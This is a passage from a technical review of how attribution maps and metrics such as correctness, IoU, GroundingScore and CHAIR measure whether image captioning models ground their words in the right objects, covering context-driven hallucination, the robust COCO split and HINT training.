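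Their baseline, an extended version of Up-Down, had an F1-all of 4.1 and an F1-loc of 11.8 (out of 100) on the test set. Calculated per caption, the scores were 13.2 and 31.8. The same captioner's score on the same photographs therefore varies from about 4 to 32, depending on which words count and how the results are averaged.

In another experiment, Ma and colleagues gave a captioner the true boxes, with features learned from the correct labels, and trained its attention on the annotations. The captioner scored 90.8 on F1-loc per caption but only 23.2 on F1-all. A low F1-all can therefore result from a limited vocabulary as well as from poor localisation.

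All of these scores need people to draw boxes. *GroundingScore*, from *Explaining transformer-based image captioning models*, uses an object detector instead. For each step of the caption, one finds the region with the highest attribution and takes the detector's label for it. One then measures how similar in meaning each noun is to that label. The score can also look back $\delta$ steps, in case the model used the object before it wrote the word. For a noun $w_t$ at step $t$, with $c_\tau$ for the label at step $\tau$, the score is

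$$g_t(\delta) = \max_{t-\delta \,\le\, \tau \,\le\, t} \text{sim}(w_t, c_\tau),$$

averaged over the nouns in the dataset. In one of the study's examples, the region for the skis had the highest attribution one step before the word "skis". The caption scored 88.8% without looking back and 100% with $\delta = 1$.

On the COCO validation images, a standard transformer captioner scored 79.3 with Integrated Gradients at $\delta = 0$ and 85.8 with no limit on the number of earlier steps counted. The study treats such a rise as a sign of memory. But the score cannot fall as $\delta$ grows, because each extra step adds another label that might match, and the objects in a photograph are often related in meaning anyway.

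The similarity measure creates a more serious problem for our question. It compares GloVe vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words, learned from which words appear near each other in text. "Toothbrush" and "sink" are likely to be fairly similar by this measure, so a map that peaks on the sink gets partial credit for "toothbrush", which is the mistake we want to find. The detector can also hide errors, because some of the study's captioners take their regions from the same type of detector. If it labels a comb as a toothbrush, the captioner may write "toothbrush" and the score will count the word as grounded.

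*CHAIR* (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) uses no map at all. Rohrbach and colleagues defined it in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* as

$$\text{CHAIR} = \frac{\text{number of named objects that are not in the image}}{\text{number of all named objects}} .$$

A second version gives the share of captions with at least one such object. The set of objects counted as present in an image combines COCO's object labels with the objects mentioned in its human captions, and a synonym list matches words to the 80 categories.

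If a captioner writes "a bathroom sink with a toothbrush next to it" and both objects are there, CHAIR is 0 whether the model recognised the toothbrush from its bristles or guessed it from the sink. CHAIR, like CIDEr, therefore can't detect when a model gets a word right from the wrong evidence. If the photograph shows a sink without a toothbrush, the same caption has a CHAIR of 1/2. CHAIR can therefore detect the errors that a grounding failure causes when the test images contain the cue without the object.

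The table lists the inputs for each score and the result for "toothbrush" in the 100-cell photograph. The F1 result applies if the model attended most to the sink box.

| Score | What it needs | Result for "toothbrush" |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Map, object box or mask | Miss |
| Correctness | Map, object box or mask | 0.10 (0.04 by chance) |
| IoU | Map, threshold, object box or mask | 0.04 or 0.17, depending on the threshold |
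| Rank correlation | Importance of each region, object mask | 0.4 |
| F1-all and F1-loc | Attended region, object box, human captions | Correct word, not localised |
| GroundingScore | Map, detector, word vectors | Partial credit for "sink" |
| CHAIR | List of the objects in the image | No error |

### Correctness of attention, Grad-CAM and LRP

Sun and colleagues used correctness to compare attribution methods on COCO. In the earlier version of their paper, they scored 5,786 correctly named objects from a captioner similar to Up-Down and 5,488 from a simpler one with a learned gate between image and text. They raised a threshold step by step, kept only the map values above it, and plotted the average correctness at each threshold.

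LRP, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM all had higher correctness than attention. At low thresholds, plain Grad-CAM scored below LRP and Guided Grad-CAM. Sun and colleagues attribute this to resolution, since LRP and Guided Grad-CAM score individual pixels. In the coarser maps of attention and Grad-CAM, any cell on a thin toothbrush extends past the toothbrush's outline, even when the map is bright in the right place.

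Each comparison uses a single captioner, so these differences come from the maps and don't show that the captioner was well grounded. Higher correctness also doesn't make a map more faithful, because a faithful map loses points whenever the captioner relied on context.

Sun and colleagues also ran a more informative test, computing correctness using only the pixels with negative scores. For LRP it was low, as expected if negative scores mark evidence against the word. For Guided Grad-CAM it was high, so positive and negative scores were both concentrated on the object, and the sign had no clear meaning. This fits the resemblance to an edge detector that Adebayo and colleagues found, since a map that only marked object edges could also score well on correctness. Sun and colleagues argue that Guided Grad-CAM's good localisation makes it worth considering even though it fails the sanity checks.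 That seems reasonable for finding objects, but not for finding out what produced a word.

*Explain and Improve* repeats the comparison with two other captioners, one of which has eight attention heads. Each head gives its own map, and the paper scores each word by the head with the highest correctness. For example, if the eight heads put 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 9 and 50% of their weight on the toothbrush, averaging them would give a correctness of 0.10, while taking the best one would give 0.50.

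One reason to take the best head is that heads can specialise, and an average would hide one that reliably finds objects. But choosing the best head requires the true box, and a different head can win for each word. The result shows that some head was on the toothbrush, but the word may have depended on the other seven. Even with random maps, keeping the best of eight would beat chance. Sun and colleagues conclude that multi-head attention has better grounding, but part of its advantage over single-head attention may come from selecting the best head.

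### How object size, loose boxes and word selection affect the scores

Large objects raise correctness whatever the model does. For a sofa that fills 90% of a photograph, an evenly spread map scores 0.9. Liu and colleagues allow for this by reporting the score of uniform attention as a baseline. On Flickr30k, the soft-attention captioner of Xu and colleagues had a correctness of 0.38 for human-written captions, against 0.32 for uniform attention. The toothbrush map also beats its baseline by 0.06, with 0.10 against 0.04, but its score is 2.5 times the baseline, while the captioner's is only 1.2 times. An average over objects of different sizes is therefore hard to interpret unless the results are also broken down by box size, as Liu and colleagues do in one of their comparisons.

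A small error in position lowers the IoU of a small object much more than that of a large one. If a box of two by two cells is off by one cell horizontally or vertically, it shares two cells with the true box out of the six they cover together, an IoU of 0.33. A box of four by five cells with the same error still has an IoU of at least 0.6. At a threshold of 0.5, only the larger box counts as a success.

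A loose box can raise a map's score for highlighting the surroundings. A toothbrush that lies diagonally across four cells needs a box of 16, and in our photograph that box could include five cells of the sink. The correctness of the same map would then rise from 0.10 to 0.29, mostly because of the sink. The chance level would also rise, from 0.04 to 0.16, so comparing with chance corrects for part of the effect. Using a mask of the toothbrush's outline instead of a box avoids the problem.

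The score also depends on which words are evaluated. Scoring a generated caption requires knowing which box each word refers to, but the annotations cover only the words in the human captions. Liu and colleagues therefore scored only phrases that matched a human caption word for word, and Sun and colleagues scored only correctly named objects. The alternative is to feed the model the human caption one word at a time and score its attention for every noun phrase.

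Both models scored higher on their own captions than on human captions. The correctness of the soft-attention captioner was 0.38 on human captions and 0.52 on its own. For the model in *Areas of Attention for Image Captioning* (2016), the figures were 42.4% and 68.5%. Object size explains part of the difference. The phrases that the soft-attention captioner got right referred to larger objects on average, so the uniform baseline in Liu and colleagues' results also rose, from 0.32 to 0.40.

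Size doesn't explain all of it, since the gain over the baseline also doubled, from 0.06 to 0.12. One possible reason is that models localise objects better when they name them correctly. Another is that, as Ma and colleagues point out, this kind of captioner has to set its attention before the next word is available. If the human caption continues with "comb" but the model was about to generate "toothbrush", its attention may be on the toothbrush. This counts as an error even though the attention matches the model's own word.

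Scoring only correct words also makes models hard to compare. A captioner that often hallucinates isn't penalised, because its wrong words are left out of the average. If one captioner correctly names only sofas and beds while another also names toothbrushes and forks, the second may get a lower correctness score because it was evaluated on harder objects. Scoring both on the words they have in common removes this bias, but leaves out the toothbrushes and forks.

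## When and why do captioning models rely on the surroundings?

In one photograph of a zebra and a giraffe, an Up-Down captioner seems to have based each animal's name on the other animal. The map for "zebra" highlighted the giraffe, and the map for "giraffe" highlighted the zebra (Selvaraju et al., *Taking a HINT*, first version). A model could learn this from photographs in which the two animals appear together, because either animal then makes the other's name likely.

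Both words came from a human caption, so the maps don't show that the captioner would have written them. In a similar case from visual question answering in the same paper, the model wrongly answered "no" when asked whether a person was screaming. Its map for the correct answer, "yes", covered a bear in the picture but not the person's face.

Our bathroom photograph is invented, but *Aligning where to see and what to tell* reports a real case in which a model's caption turned a baby's toothbrush into a slice of pizza. The model receives a "scene vector" as well as the image regions. The vector has 80 numbers, one for each topic that an algorithm found in the COCO captions, and a separate network estimates it from the whole photograph. With this vector, the model described the photograph correctly. When the researchers replaced it with a vector for food, the caption said the baby was holding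 a slice of pizza, and when they used one for sport, it said the baby was holding a baseball bat.

The researchers changed only the scene input, so that change must have caused the new word. This makes the experiment stronger evidence than a map. But they set the scene vector to a single topic, whereas the network's own estimate for a photograph is a mixture of topics, so the scene probably has less influence in normal use.

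The preceding words in a caption can have the same effect as a scene. The captioner in *Watch What You Just Said* turns the words written so far into a mask, a list of numbers that strengthens or weakens each feature of the image. The paper attributes two failures to these words. For the first, it argues that "a man sitting" directed the model towards things a man can sit on, and that a sofa was a reasonable candidate given the training data. (The caption printed with the picture mentions a bed.) In the second, the model wrote that a child was holding a stuffed animal, where two other captioners mentioned a dog. The paper attributes this to training photographs of people holding stuffed animals. Both explanations are plausible, but the paper doesn't test them, for instance by changing the preceding words while keeping the image the same.

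Researchers selected all of these pictures, so the pictures show that such failures happen but not how often. Selvaraju and colleagues measured an average over many images. For object words in the human captions of the robust test images, they computed the rank correlation between the importance of each region and the object masks. The correlation averaged 0.008 for a captioner with standard training, which means that the regions showing the object were on average practically no more important than the others.

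That figure is good evidence that the importance scores in this captioner's maps weren't higher for the named objects, but only weak evidence about what the captioner used. It doesn't show that the captioner relied on context instead, because the correlation would also be close to zero if the scores were mostly noise.

### Why training favours a large, reliable cue

Context often helps a model predict which objects are in an image. *Women also Snowboard* (Hendricks, 2018) gives the example of a computer mouse, which is easier to predict if there is also a computer in the image.

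Suppose a training set contains 10,000 photographs. A bathroom sink appears in 500 of them, and 200 of those also show a toothbrush. Of the 9,500 photographs without a sink, only 20 show a toothbrush. So

$$P(\text{toothbrush} \mid \text{sink}) = \frac{200}{500} = 0.40, \qquad P(\text{toothbrush} \mid \text{no sink}) = \frac{20}{9500} \approx 0.002 .$$

Toothbrushes are small, so suppose the network has learned only a weak feature for them, a pale streak. Whether or not there is a sink, it detects a streak in 60% of photographs that show a toothbrush and in 5% of those that don't. The table gives the share of photographs that show a toothbrush for each combination of streak and sink.

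| | Streak detected | No streak detected |
|---|---|---|
| Sink | 120 of 135 (89%) | 80 of 365 (22%) |
| No sink | 12 of 486 (2.5%) | 8 of 9,014 (0.1%) |

A toothbrush is far more likely given a sink without a streak (22%) than a streak without a sink (2.5%), so the sink affects the probability more than the visual evidence of the toothbrush itself. If no other word has a probability above 22% after "a bathroom sink with a", a captioner that picks the most probable word will write "toothbrush" even though it has detected no streak. It will probably leave out a toothbrush on an office desk, where there is no sink.

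These probabilities are correct for this training set, so no model could do better with the same two clues, and relying on the sink isn't a failure to learn from the data.

We can also calculate how much each clue is worth during training. Treat the toothbrush as a yes-or-no prediction. The loss for one photograph is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true answer. If the model makes the best use of the clues it has, the average loss is:

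| Clues used | Average loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.106 |
| Streak | 0.082 |
| Sink | 0.048 |
| Both | 0.036 |

Learning to use the streak lowers the loss by 0.024 if the model has no other clue, but by only 0.012 if the model already uses the sink. The sink therefore halves the benefit of learning what a toothbrush looks like, and the loss doesn't correct for this because it scores only the words.

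How much the network relies on context depends on how well it can detect the object. Suppose it had a much better feature, which it detected in 99% of the photographs with a toothbrush and 0.1% of the others. The probability of a toothbrush would then be below 1% in a photograph with a sink but not the feature, and 68% in one with the feature but no sink. We would therefore expect captioners, like people, to rely on context mainly for objects that are small or hard to recognise, and models with poor visual features to rely on it more.

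The same reasoning applies to the preceding words. On ordinary test sets, captioners score better when they use more context of either kind. In *Watch What You Just Said*, a model had a CIDEr score of 94.6 (multiplied by 100, as in the rest of this section) when its mask depended on only the last word, and 98.1 when the mask depended on the whole caption so far. In *Aligning where to see and what to tell*, adding the scene vector to a simple captioner raised CIDEr from 70.7 to 74.3. These gains are averages over test sets, so they are better evidence than the selected pictures. They show that context improves captions, but they don't show that the models used it in place of the object.

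How much a word draws on the text also depends on its position in the caption. The captioner in *Knowing When to Look* has a learned gate that sets how much the image influences each word. This influence is usually large for "a" at the start of a caption, where the model needs the image to determine whether there is one object or several, and much smaller for "a" in "on a table". In the paper's examples, it was above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 for words such as "doughnuts" and "snowboard". But the gate covers the image as a whole, so a high value for "toothbrush" could mean that the model relied on the sink rather than a toothbrush.

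### Misread images or predictable words?

Rohrbach and colleagues investigated whether hallucinated objects come mainly from the image or from the text. They first compared captioners on COCO, all of which use LSTMs to write the caption. FC and LRCN have no attention and receive the whole image as one vector, FC at the start and LRCN at every step. Att2In has attention over a grid of features. They also included Up-Down, with attention over either a grid or boxes, and the captioner from *Neural Baby Talk* (2018), which uses an object detector's results to write the sentence.

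Most of these models were trained both in the standard way and with *self-critical* training, which uses reinforcement learning to raise the CIDEr score of the model's own captions. The table gives CIDEr and the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object (the per-caption version of CHAIR).

| Model | CIDEr, standard | Hallucinating captions, standard | CIDEr, self-critical | Hallucinating captions, self-critical |
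|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 17.7% | 93.0 | 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 | 15.4% | 103.9 | 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 10.8% | 106.7 | 12.2% |
| Up-Down, grid | 107.6 | 8.4% | 117.2 | 13.6% |
| Up-Down, boxes | 113.7 | 8.3% | 120.6 | 10.4% |
| *Neural Baby Talk* | 105.1 | 7.4% | – | – |

With standard training, the models with attention hallucinated less than those without. Self-critical training raised CIDEr for every model that received it, but it also raised hallucination in all three models with attention. For Up-Down with a grid, the rate rose from 8.4% to 13.6%. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that CIDEr doesn't penalise hallucinated objects enough, which fits the calculation above. If many human captions of bathrooms mention a toothbrush, adding one to every bathroom caption may raise the average score, even though some of the images don't show a toothbrush.

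Part of this effect may come from how the captions were chosen. The table's results come from *beam search*, which keeps several partial captions at each step (here five) and then picks the most probable complete one. Beam search reduced hallucination after standard training but sometimes increased it after self-critical training. When Att2In instead took the most probable word at each step, its rate after self-critical training was 10.8% rather than 12.2%. That is no higher than its rate after standard training in the table, so this model's increase depends on the search as well as the training.

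One captioner hallucinated less when it was trained to produce captions that a second network could not tell from human ones. Its hallucination rate was 8.2%, against 10.7% with standard training, but its CIDEr score was much lower (79.3 against 100.4). Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that hallucinated objects help the second network recognise machine-written captions, so the captioner learns to avoid hallucinating.

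#### Two tests of where the errors come from

To look for causes, Rohrbach and colleagues compared each hallucinated word with the predictions of two other models, one given only the image and the other only the text. The image model is a classifier that uses the same visual features as the captioners to estimate which of the 80 COCO categories appear in a photograph. The *image consistency* of a word $w$ is the probability $P(w \mid I)$ that this classifier gives it for image $I$.

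The text model is an LSTM trained on COCO captions, which predicts each word from the preceding ones without the image. It ranks the whole vocabulary at each step. If the hallucinated word $w_t$ has rank $R(w_t)$, then

$$\text{language consistency} = \frac{1}{R(w_t)} .$$

In the paper's example, a captioner wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but the image contained no fork. The text model ranked "fork" first for that position, so the language consistency is 1. The image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, but no fork. The error therefore seems to come from the language prior rather than from a misread image.

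For a controlled comparison, the researchers took the grid version of Up-Down apart step by step. They replaced attention with a plain average over the grid, then took away the grid itself, then removed one of the two LSTMs, and finally gave the model the image only at the start, which makes it the same as FC. The hallucination rates were 10.8% for the full model, 14.2% without attention, 25.7% without the grid, 25.7% with one LSTM and 23.6% for FC. (The first and last are higher than for the same designs in the table above, so only comparisons within this series are safe.)

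Removing the grid of features for each location did far more damage than removing attention. Rohrbach and colleagues conclude that much of the advantage of attention models comes from having these features, not from attention. The large jump is between two models that both average over the image, but one first processes each location with a learned layer. That layer might strengthen the signal from a small object, such as a toothbrush, before averaging dilutes it. The paper didn't test this explanation, but it would fit our expectation that models with poorer visual features rely more on context.

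In this series, the models that hallucinated less made errors more consistent with the image model, while the errors of those that hallucinated more were more consistent with the text model. One simple explanation is that all of them misread some photographs, and the weaker ones also fill gaps with likely words. FC's errors changed in a similar way during training, from being more consistent with the text model at first to being more consistent with the image model towards the end. Rohrbach and colleagues infer that captioners learn to write fluently before they learn to use the image.

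These tests separate the influence of the text from that of the image, but they can't show whether an error came from misreading an object or from its surroundings. The image model learned from whole photographs, so it can also predict a toothbrush because the photograph contains a sink. If a captioner makes the same mistake, the error counts as consistent with the image, just as it would if the captioner had mistaken a comb for a toothbrush. The text test has a related weakness, because the preceding words describe the image. An error after "a bathroom sink with a" could come from those words or from the sink in the picture, and would have high language consistency either way.

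#### Which objects, and after which words?

Captioning models mostly hallucinate objects that one would expect in the scene. Furniture accounted for 20% to 50% of hallucinated objects, depending on the model, and the most common one for nearly every model was a dining table. It often followed the words "sitting" or "top", as in "a pile of luggage sitting on top of a table". The word "kitchen" often came before a hallucinated sink, and "laying" before a hallucinated bed. Models also tended to hallucinate a laptop when the photograph contained a cat, and a chair when it contained a dog.

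Rohrbach and colleagues found these patterns by analysing the models' captions, but the only figure they give is the share of furniture, and their examples are selected pictures. We can't tell, for example, how often a captioner writes "sink" after "kitchen" when the picture does contain a sink. Tables are also common in COCO, so even a model that guessed at random from the training captions would often name a table that isn't in the picture.

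Two captioners described a photograph of a bathroom as "a couple of cats laying on top of a bed". The language prior explains this error better than the surroundings do, because the room made a bed unlikely while the word "laying" made it likely. When a captioner invents a sink in a kitchen, we can't tell which explanation is right, since the room and the word "kitchen" both favour a sink.

On average, the hallucinated object was the sixth word of a nine-word caption. Rohrbach and colleagues take this as a sign that earlier words may have triggered the hallucination. That is possible, but many captions also name a real object near the end, and the paper doesn't give the average position of correctly named objects for comparison.

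There is better evidence that a hallucinated word affects the words after it. The researchers made a second version of Up-Down in which the names of absent objects had almost zero probability. Both versions wrote the same caption up to the first hallucinated word, but the words after it differed 47.3% of the time. In some cases one hallucination led to another, as when an invented dog was followed by an invented frisbee.

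This is a real intervention, since the image and the model's parameters were the same in both versions. But even in a correct caption, a different word often requires a different continuation. The 47.3% therefore measures how strongly captioners depend on their own previous words in general, not how often one hallucination causes the next.

### What happens when the usual pairs are missing?

If captioners learn that toothbrushes come with sinks, their captions should get worse on photographs with unfamiliar combinations of objects. *Neural Baby Talk* introduced the robust split to test captioners on such photographs. The researchers pooled COCO's official training and validation images and counted how often each pair of the 80 categories appeared together. They then moved photographs into the test set one pair at a time, starting with the rarest pairs. They kept at least half of the instances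 of every category in the training set so that a model would still see enough examples of each object.

The final split has 110,234 training images, 3,915 validation images and 9,138 test images. The training images include every object in the test images, but not the same combinations of objects. For instance, a captioner might learn "toothbrush" from hundreds of bathroom photos and then have to describe a toothbrush next to a skateboard.

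*Neural Baby Talk* reports that all the models it tested generally scored two to three points lower than on the usual split. Rohrbach and colleagues found that the size of the drop depends on the score. For the four models they tested on both splits, CIDEr fell by 12 to 20 points, while METEOR and SPICE, two other text-based scores, fell by about one to two and a half.

| Model | CIDEr, usual split | CIDEr, robust split | Hallucinating captions, usual split | Hallucinating captions, robust split |
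|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC | 95.8 | 76.2 | 15.4% | 21.3% |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 85.8 | 10.8% | 14.1% |
| Up-Down, grid | 107.6 | 89.8 | 8.4% | 11.3% |
| *Neural Baby Talk* | 105.1 | 93.5 | 7.4% | 6.2% |

Selvaraju and colleagues found a similar drop with their own implementation of Up-Down, whose CIDEr score was 106 on the usual split and 90 on the robust one.

The hallucination rates of FC, Att2In and Up-Down all rose by roughly a third (between 31% and 38%). Att2In and Up-Down, which use attention, had lower rates than FC on both splits, but their relative increases were similar to FC's. We would expect smaller increases if attention made captioners depend less on familiar pairs.

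The captioner from *Neural Baby Talk* seems to be an exception, since its rate fell, but its object detector had been trained on images from the robust test set. Rohrbach and colleagues therefore call the comparison not completely fair. We can't conclude from this result whether a detector protects a captioner from unfamiliar combinations.

These figures are averages over thousands of photographs, but they don't isolate the effect of context. Photographs with rare pairs may also be more cluttered, for example, and models can hallucinate more on unfamiliar photographs for reasons unrelated to pairs. Rohrbach and colleagues also tested Up-Down on a split whose training set leaves out certain objects altogether. The share of captions with a hallucinated object rose from 8.4% to 12.1%, slightly more than on the robust split. The model lacked the right words for the omitted objects, so it might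 have named other objects even if it had relied on the correct part of the image.

In the consistency tests, hallucinated words were less consistent with the image model on the robust split than on the usual split, while their language consistency was similar across the models. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that the captioners depend heavily on language when the combination of objects is new. But the image model may also be less reliable on unusual photographs. If it gives lower probabilities to most objects in them, image consistency will fall even if the captioners make the same kinds of errors as on the usual split.

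## Does training on explanations make a captioner rely on the object?

*Explanation-based training* uses attribution maps to change what a model relies on, not only to inspect it. HINT, by Selvaraju and colleagues, adds a loss that rises when the regions showing an object influence its name less than other regions do. LRP-inference fine-tuning, by Sun and colleagues, strengthens whatever supported the model's own words, without using information about where objects are.

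HINT shifted importance towards the named objects, and LRP-inference fine-tuning made most of the captioners somewhat more precise. But neither paper tested whether the retrained captioners stop naming an object when it is removed from the image.

### How HINT works

Human Importance-aware Network Tuning (HINT) starts with a captioner that has finished its ordinary training (here Up-Down) and trains it further on human captions. For each object word in a caption, it ranks the region proposals twice, once by how well they match the object's annotated location and once by how strongly they affect the word's score. Training then brings the second ranking closer to the first.

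The annotated ranking requires a map of the evidence for each word. Nobody has recorded which parts of COCO photographs people use when they write captions, so Selvaraju and colleagues used the dataset's object masks. They linked 830 visual words to the 80 COCO categories, so that "child", "man" and "woman" all share the masks for people. They used only 6% of the masks, to match the amount of human data they had for visual question answering (VQA).

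Let $A_{ij}$ be 1 where the mask covers cell $(i,j)$ and 0 elsewhere, $a_r$ the area of region $r$, and $hw$ the area of the image. The method computes the average of the map inside the region and outside it:

$$E_{\text{in}} = \frac{1}{a_r}\sum_{(i,j)\in r} A_{ij}, \qquad E_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{hw-a_r}\sum_{(i,j)\notin r} A_{ij} .$$

The human importance of the region is then

$$s_r = \frac{E_{\text{in}}}{E_{\text{in}}+E_{\text{out}}} .$$

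In the bathroom photograph with 100 cells, the toothbrush fills 4 cells, the sink box fills 20, and they share one. For a region that fits the toothbrush exactly, $E_{\text{in}}$ is 1 and $E_{\text{out}}$ is 0, so its importance is 1.0. For the sink box, $E_{\text{in}}$ is 1/20 and $E_{\text{out}}$ is 3/80, which gives an importance of 0.57. The mirror contains no part of the toothbrush, so its importance is 0.

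Only 5% of the sink box is toothbrush, but it scores fairly high because the formula compares it with the rest of the image, where toothbrush cells are even rarer. Any box that contains the whole toothbrush scores 1.0, however large it is, so the box for the whole counter ties with the toothbrush's own box, and HINT ranks neither above the other.

The model's ranking of regions uses each region's gradient importance $\alpha^r$ for the word in the human caption, even if the model would have chosen another word. If the model prefers "comb", no part of the photograph is the right evidence for that word, so there is no correct map to compare with the model's map for "comb".

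Suppose the gradients of the word "toothbrush" are 0.5 for the toothbrush region, 2.0 for the sink and 0.1 for the mirror. Gradients have no fixed range, so their sizes can't be compared with the human scores, which lie between 0 and 1. HINT only checks whether the gradients and the human scores rank each pair of regions in the same order. If they don't, it adds the difference between the two gradients to the loss.

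| Pair | Human importance | Gradient | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toothbrush and sink | 1.0 > 0.57 | 0.5 < 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Toothbrush and mirror | 1.0 > 0 | 0.5 > 0.1 | 0 |
| Sink and mirror | 0.57 > 0 | 2.0 > 0.1 | 0 |

One pair is misordered, and the loss is 1.5. In general, if $S$ is the set of misordered pairs, and $r$ is the region in each pair that should rank higher,

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{(r',r)\in S} \left|\alpha^{r'} - \alpha^{r}\right| .$$

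This loss reaches zero as soon as the gradients are in the right order. If they were 1.01 for the toothbrush and 1.00 for the sink, the loss would be zero, even though the word would depend almost equally on both.

The loss also falls if all the gradients shrink. Dividing the three gradients by ten leaves the toothbrush and the sink in the wrong order but lowers the loss from 1.5 to 0.15. A captioner that ignored the image completely would have gradients of zero and no ranking loss at all, although none of its words would be grounded. HINT therefore keeps the ordinary captioning loss, called the task loss, which rewards the model for predicting the words of the human caption:

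$$L_{\text{HINT}} = L_{\text{rank}} + \lambda L_{\text{task}} .$$

$\lambda$ sets the weight of the task loss. The first version of the paper gives a similar reason for including this loss, namely that it keeps the parameters close to their earlier values and prevents "arbitrary scaling". The task loss is a weaker safeguard for words that are easy to predict from the preceding text, because after "a bathroom sink with a", a captioner could lose some of its sensitivity to the image and still give "toothbrush" a high probability.

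#### Training on a gradient

Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss, which is how the loss changes with each parameter. In HINT, the loss contains $\alpha$, which is itself a gradient, so training has to compute the gradient of a gradient, known as a second-order gradient.

A very small model shows what this does. Let the score for "toothbrush" be

$$o = w_1 P_1 + w_2 P_2 ,$$

where $P_1$ is the strength of a toothbrush feature and $P_2$ that of a sink feature. The gradient of the score with respect to $P_1$ is $w_1$, and with respect to $P_2$ it is $w_2$. If $w_1$ is 0.5 and $w_2$ is 2.0, as in the example above, the ranking loss is $w_2 - w_1 = 1.5$. Training lowers it by raising $w_1$ and lowering $w_2$ in equal steps. With steps of 0.1, the order is right after eight steps, when $w_1$ is 1.3 and $w_2$ is 1.2.

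If both features have a value of 1, the score is 2.5 before and after training, so the model is equally confident in the word. But after training, removing the toothbrush lowers the score by 1.3 instead of 0.5. The sink alone then produces a score of 1.2 instead of 2.0, so the model is less likely to hallucinate a toothbrush. HINT is meant to have this effect on a captioner.

Up-Down has many more parameters, and a HINT update can change any parameter between the region and the word, including those after the attention layer. For captions, Selvaraju and colleagues applied the ranking loss only at steps where the human caption has one of the 830 visual words.

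### Did the captions or the maps change?

The results come from two captioners, one trained on the usual split of COCO and one on the robust split, in which object pairings differ between training and test. The table gives the figures from the conference version of the paper, with CIDEr multiplied by 100.

| Measure | Before HINT | After HINT |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with object masks, robust split | 0.008 | 0.17 |
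| CIDEr, robust split | 90 | 92 |
| CIDEr, usual split | 106 | 104 |

The small changes in CIDEr are in the directions we would expect if HINT made the captioner rely less on context. But the paper gives one figure per split and no measure of how much scores vary between training runs, so changes of two points could be due to chance. In the first version of the paper, Selvaraju and colleagues reported no change on the robust split. Even if the two-point gain is real, it is only an eighth of the 16-point gap between the splits.

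Selvaraju and colleagues argue that CIDEr can stay the same while grounding improves, since it scores only the text, and they cite the rank correlation as evidence. In one of their examples, a close-up of a fork, an orange, an apple and an onion, the maps for "fork", "orange" and "apple" highlighted the wrong places before HINT and the right objects afterwards. The first version of the paper reports that HINT also corrected the maps for the zebra and the giraffe, which had been swapped.

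#### How large is a correlation of 0.17?

Ties in the human ranking often keep the maximum correlation well below 1, so 0.17 may be less low than it looks. If only one of 36 regions overlaps the object and the model ranks it first, the correlation is 0.28, whatever the order of the rest. If ten regions overlap the object to different degrees and the model ranks all ten correctly, the correlation is 0.79.

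An average of 0.17 could therefore mean that the model often ranks the right region near the top, if few regions in an image overlap the object, or that it only weakly favors the right regions, if many do. How often the top-ranked region lies on the object would be easier to interpret, but the paper doesn't report this for captions.

The correlation also measures whether the model orders gradients by object masks, which is very close to what HINT's ranking loss trains it to do. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that the improvement carries over to new images and new language contexts. That matters because the captioner could have learned the right order for the training images alone. The robust split makes the result stronger, since the captioner couldn't simply reuse familiar pairings.

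It still doesn't show that the captioner relies more on the object. In the small model above, the gradient of the toothbrush feature equals the loss in score when the toothbrush is removed, because the score is a plain sum. The two can differ in a real network, where training could make the score for "toothbrush" more sensitive to slight changes in the bristles but leave the score almost as high when the toothbrush is removed. In the VQA model, gradient importance agreed only moderately with occlusion (a rank correlation of 0.48), and it may agree less well after training that directly targets the gradients.

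A direct test would be to paint the toothbrush out of the image and measure how much the probability of the word "toothbrush" falls, both for the model before HINT training and for the model after it. A much larger drop after training would be good evidence of better grounding, whatever the maps looked like.

#### Maps for other people's captions

All the maps behind the correlation are for words in human captions, and the captioner also receives the human-written words before them.

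The correlation therefore describes what would raise the score of a correct word, not what led the captioner to write its own words. The two may often agree, but the captioner might learn to use the right regions for "toothbrush" after a human-written beginning and still write the word because of the sink when it composes a caption itself.

HINT's ranking loss also excludes hallucinated words, because an absent object has no mask. A photograph of a sink without a toothbrush never adds to the loss for "toothbrush". HINT might still reduce hallucination indirectly by weakening the sink's influence, as in the small model. The paper doesn't report how often its captioners named absent objects, so we can't tell whether it did.

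Using masks also means that HINT penalises a captioner for relying more on the sink than on the toothbrush, even when the toothbrush is too small for a person to recognise without context. Such objects might account for some of the two-point drop on the usual split, but the paper doesn't break the scores down by object size.

#### Did people prefer the new maps?

Selvaraju and colleagues also asked crowd workers to compare the maps. The workers saw a human caption and two maps for one of its words, one from the captioner before HINT and one from the captioner after it. In one example, the caption described a bathroom with a large clock face on the mirror, and the maps were for the word "clock". The workers rated which model seemed more reasonable on a five-point scale, with "equally reasonable" in the middle.

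The study collected 1,000 ratings from 42 workers, five for each of 200 image pairs. Workers preferred the HINT model in 49.9% of the ratings and the original model in 33.1%, which leaves 17% with no preference. When they had a preference, they chose HINT 60% of the time.

The paper concludes that HINT makes the model more trustworthy, but the ratings measure only how plausible the maps look to people. HINT trains the gradients to match object masks, so we would expect its maps to look better. It's perhaps surprising that a third of the ratings still favoured the original model.

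### Is it enough to train the attention weights?

A simpler method is to train the attention weights to match the annotated regions. Liu and colleagues, who defined correctness for attention, had done this for captioning. Selvaraju and colleagues compared this approach with HINT by applying HINT's ranking loss to the attention weights instead of the gradients. They report this comparison only for VQA.

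There is good reason to expect less from training the attention weights than from HINT, because it doesn't directly change the layers after attention, whereas HINT can. Suppose training raises the attention weight of the toothbrush to 0.8 and lowers that of the sink to 0.2. If the later layers multiply the toothbrush feature by 0.5 and the sink feature by 4, the toothbrush contributes 0.4 to the word's score and the sink contributes 0.8. The word still depends more on the sink, even though most of the attention is on the toothbrush.

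For VQA, the human importance maps come from people who saw a blurred photograph and a question, and sharpened parts of the photograph until they could answer. These maps cover 40,554 image-question pairs, about 6% of the VQA dataset. They are better evidence than object masks of what people use, because they show which parts of the photograph people needed to answer the question.

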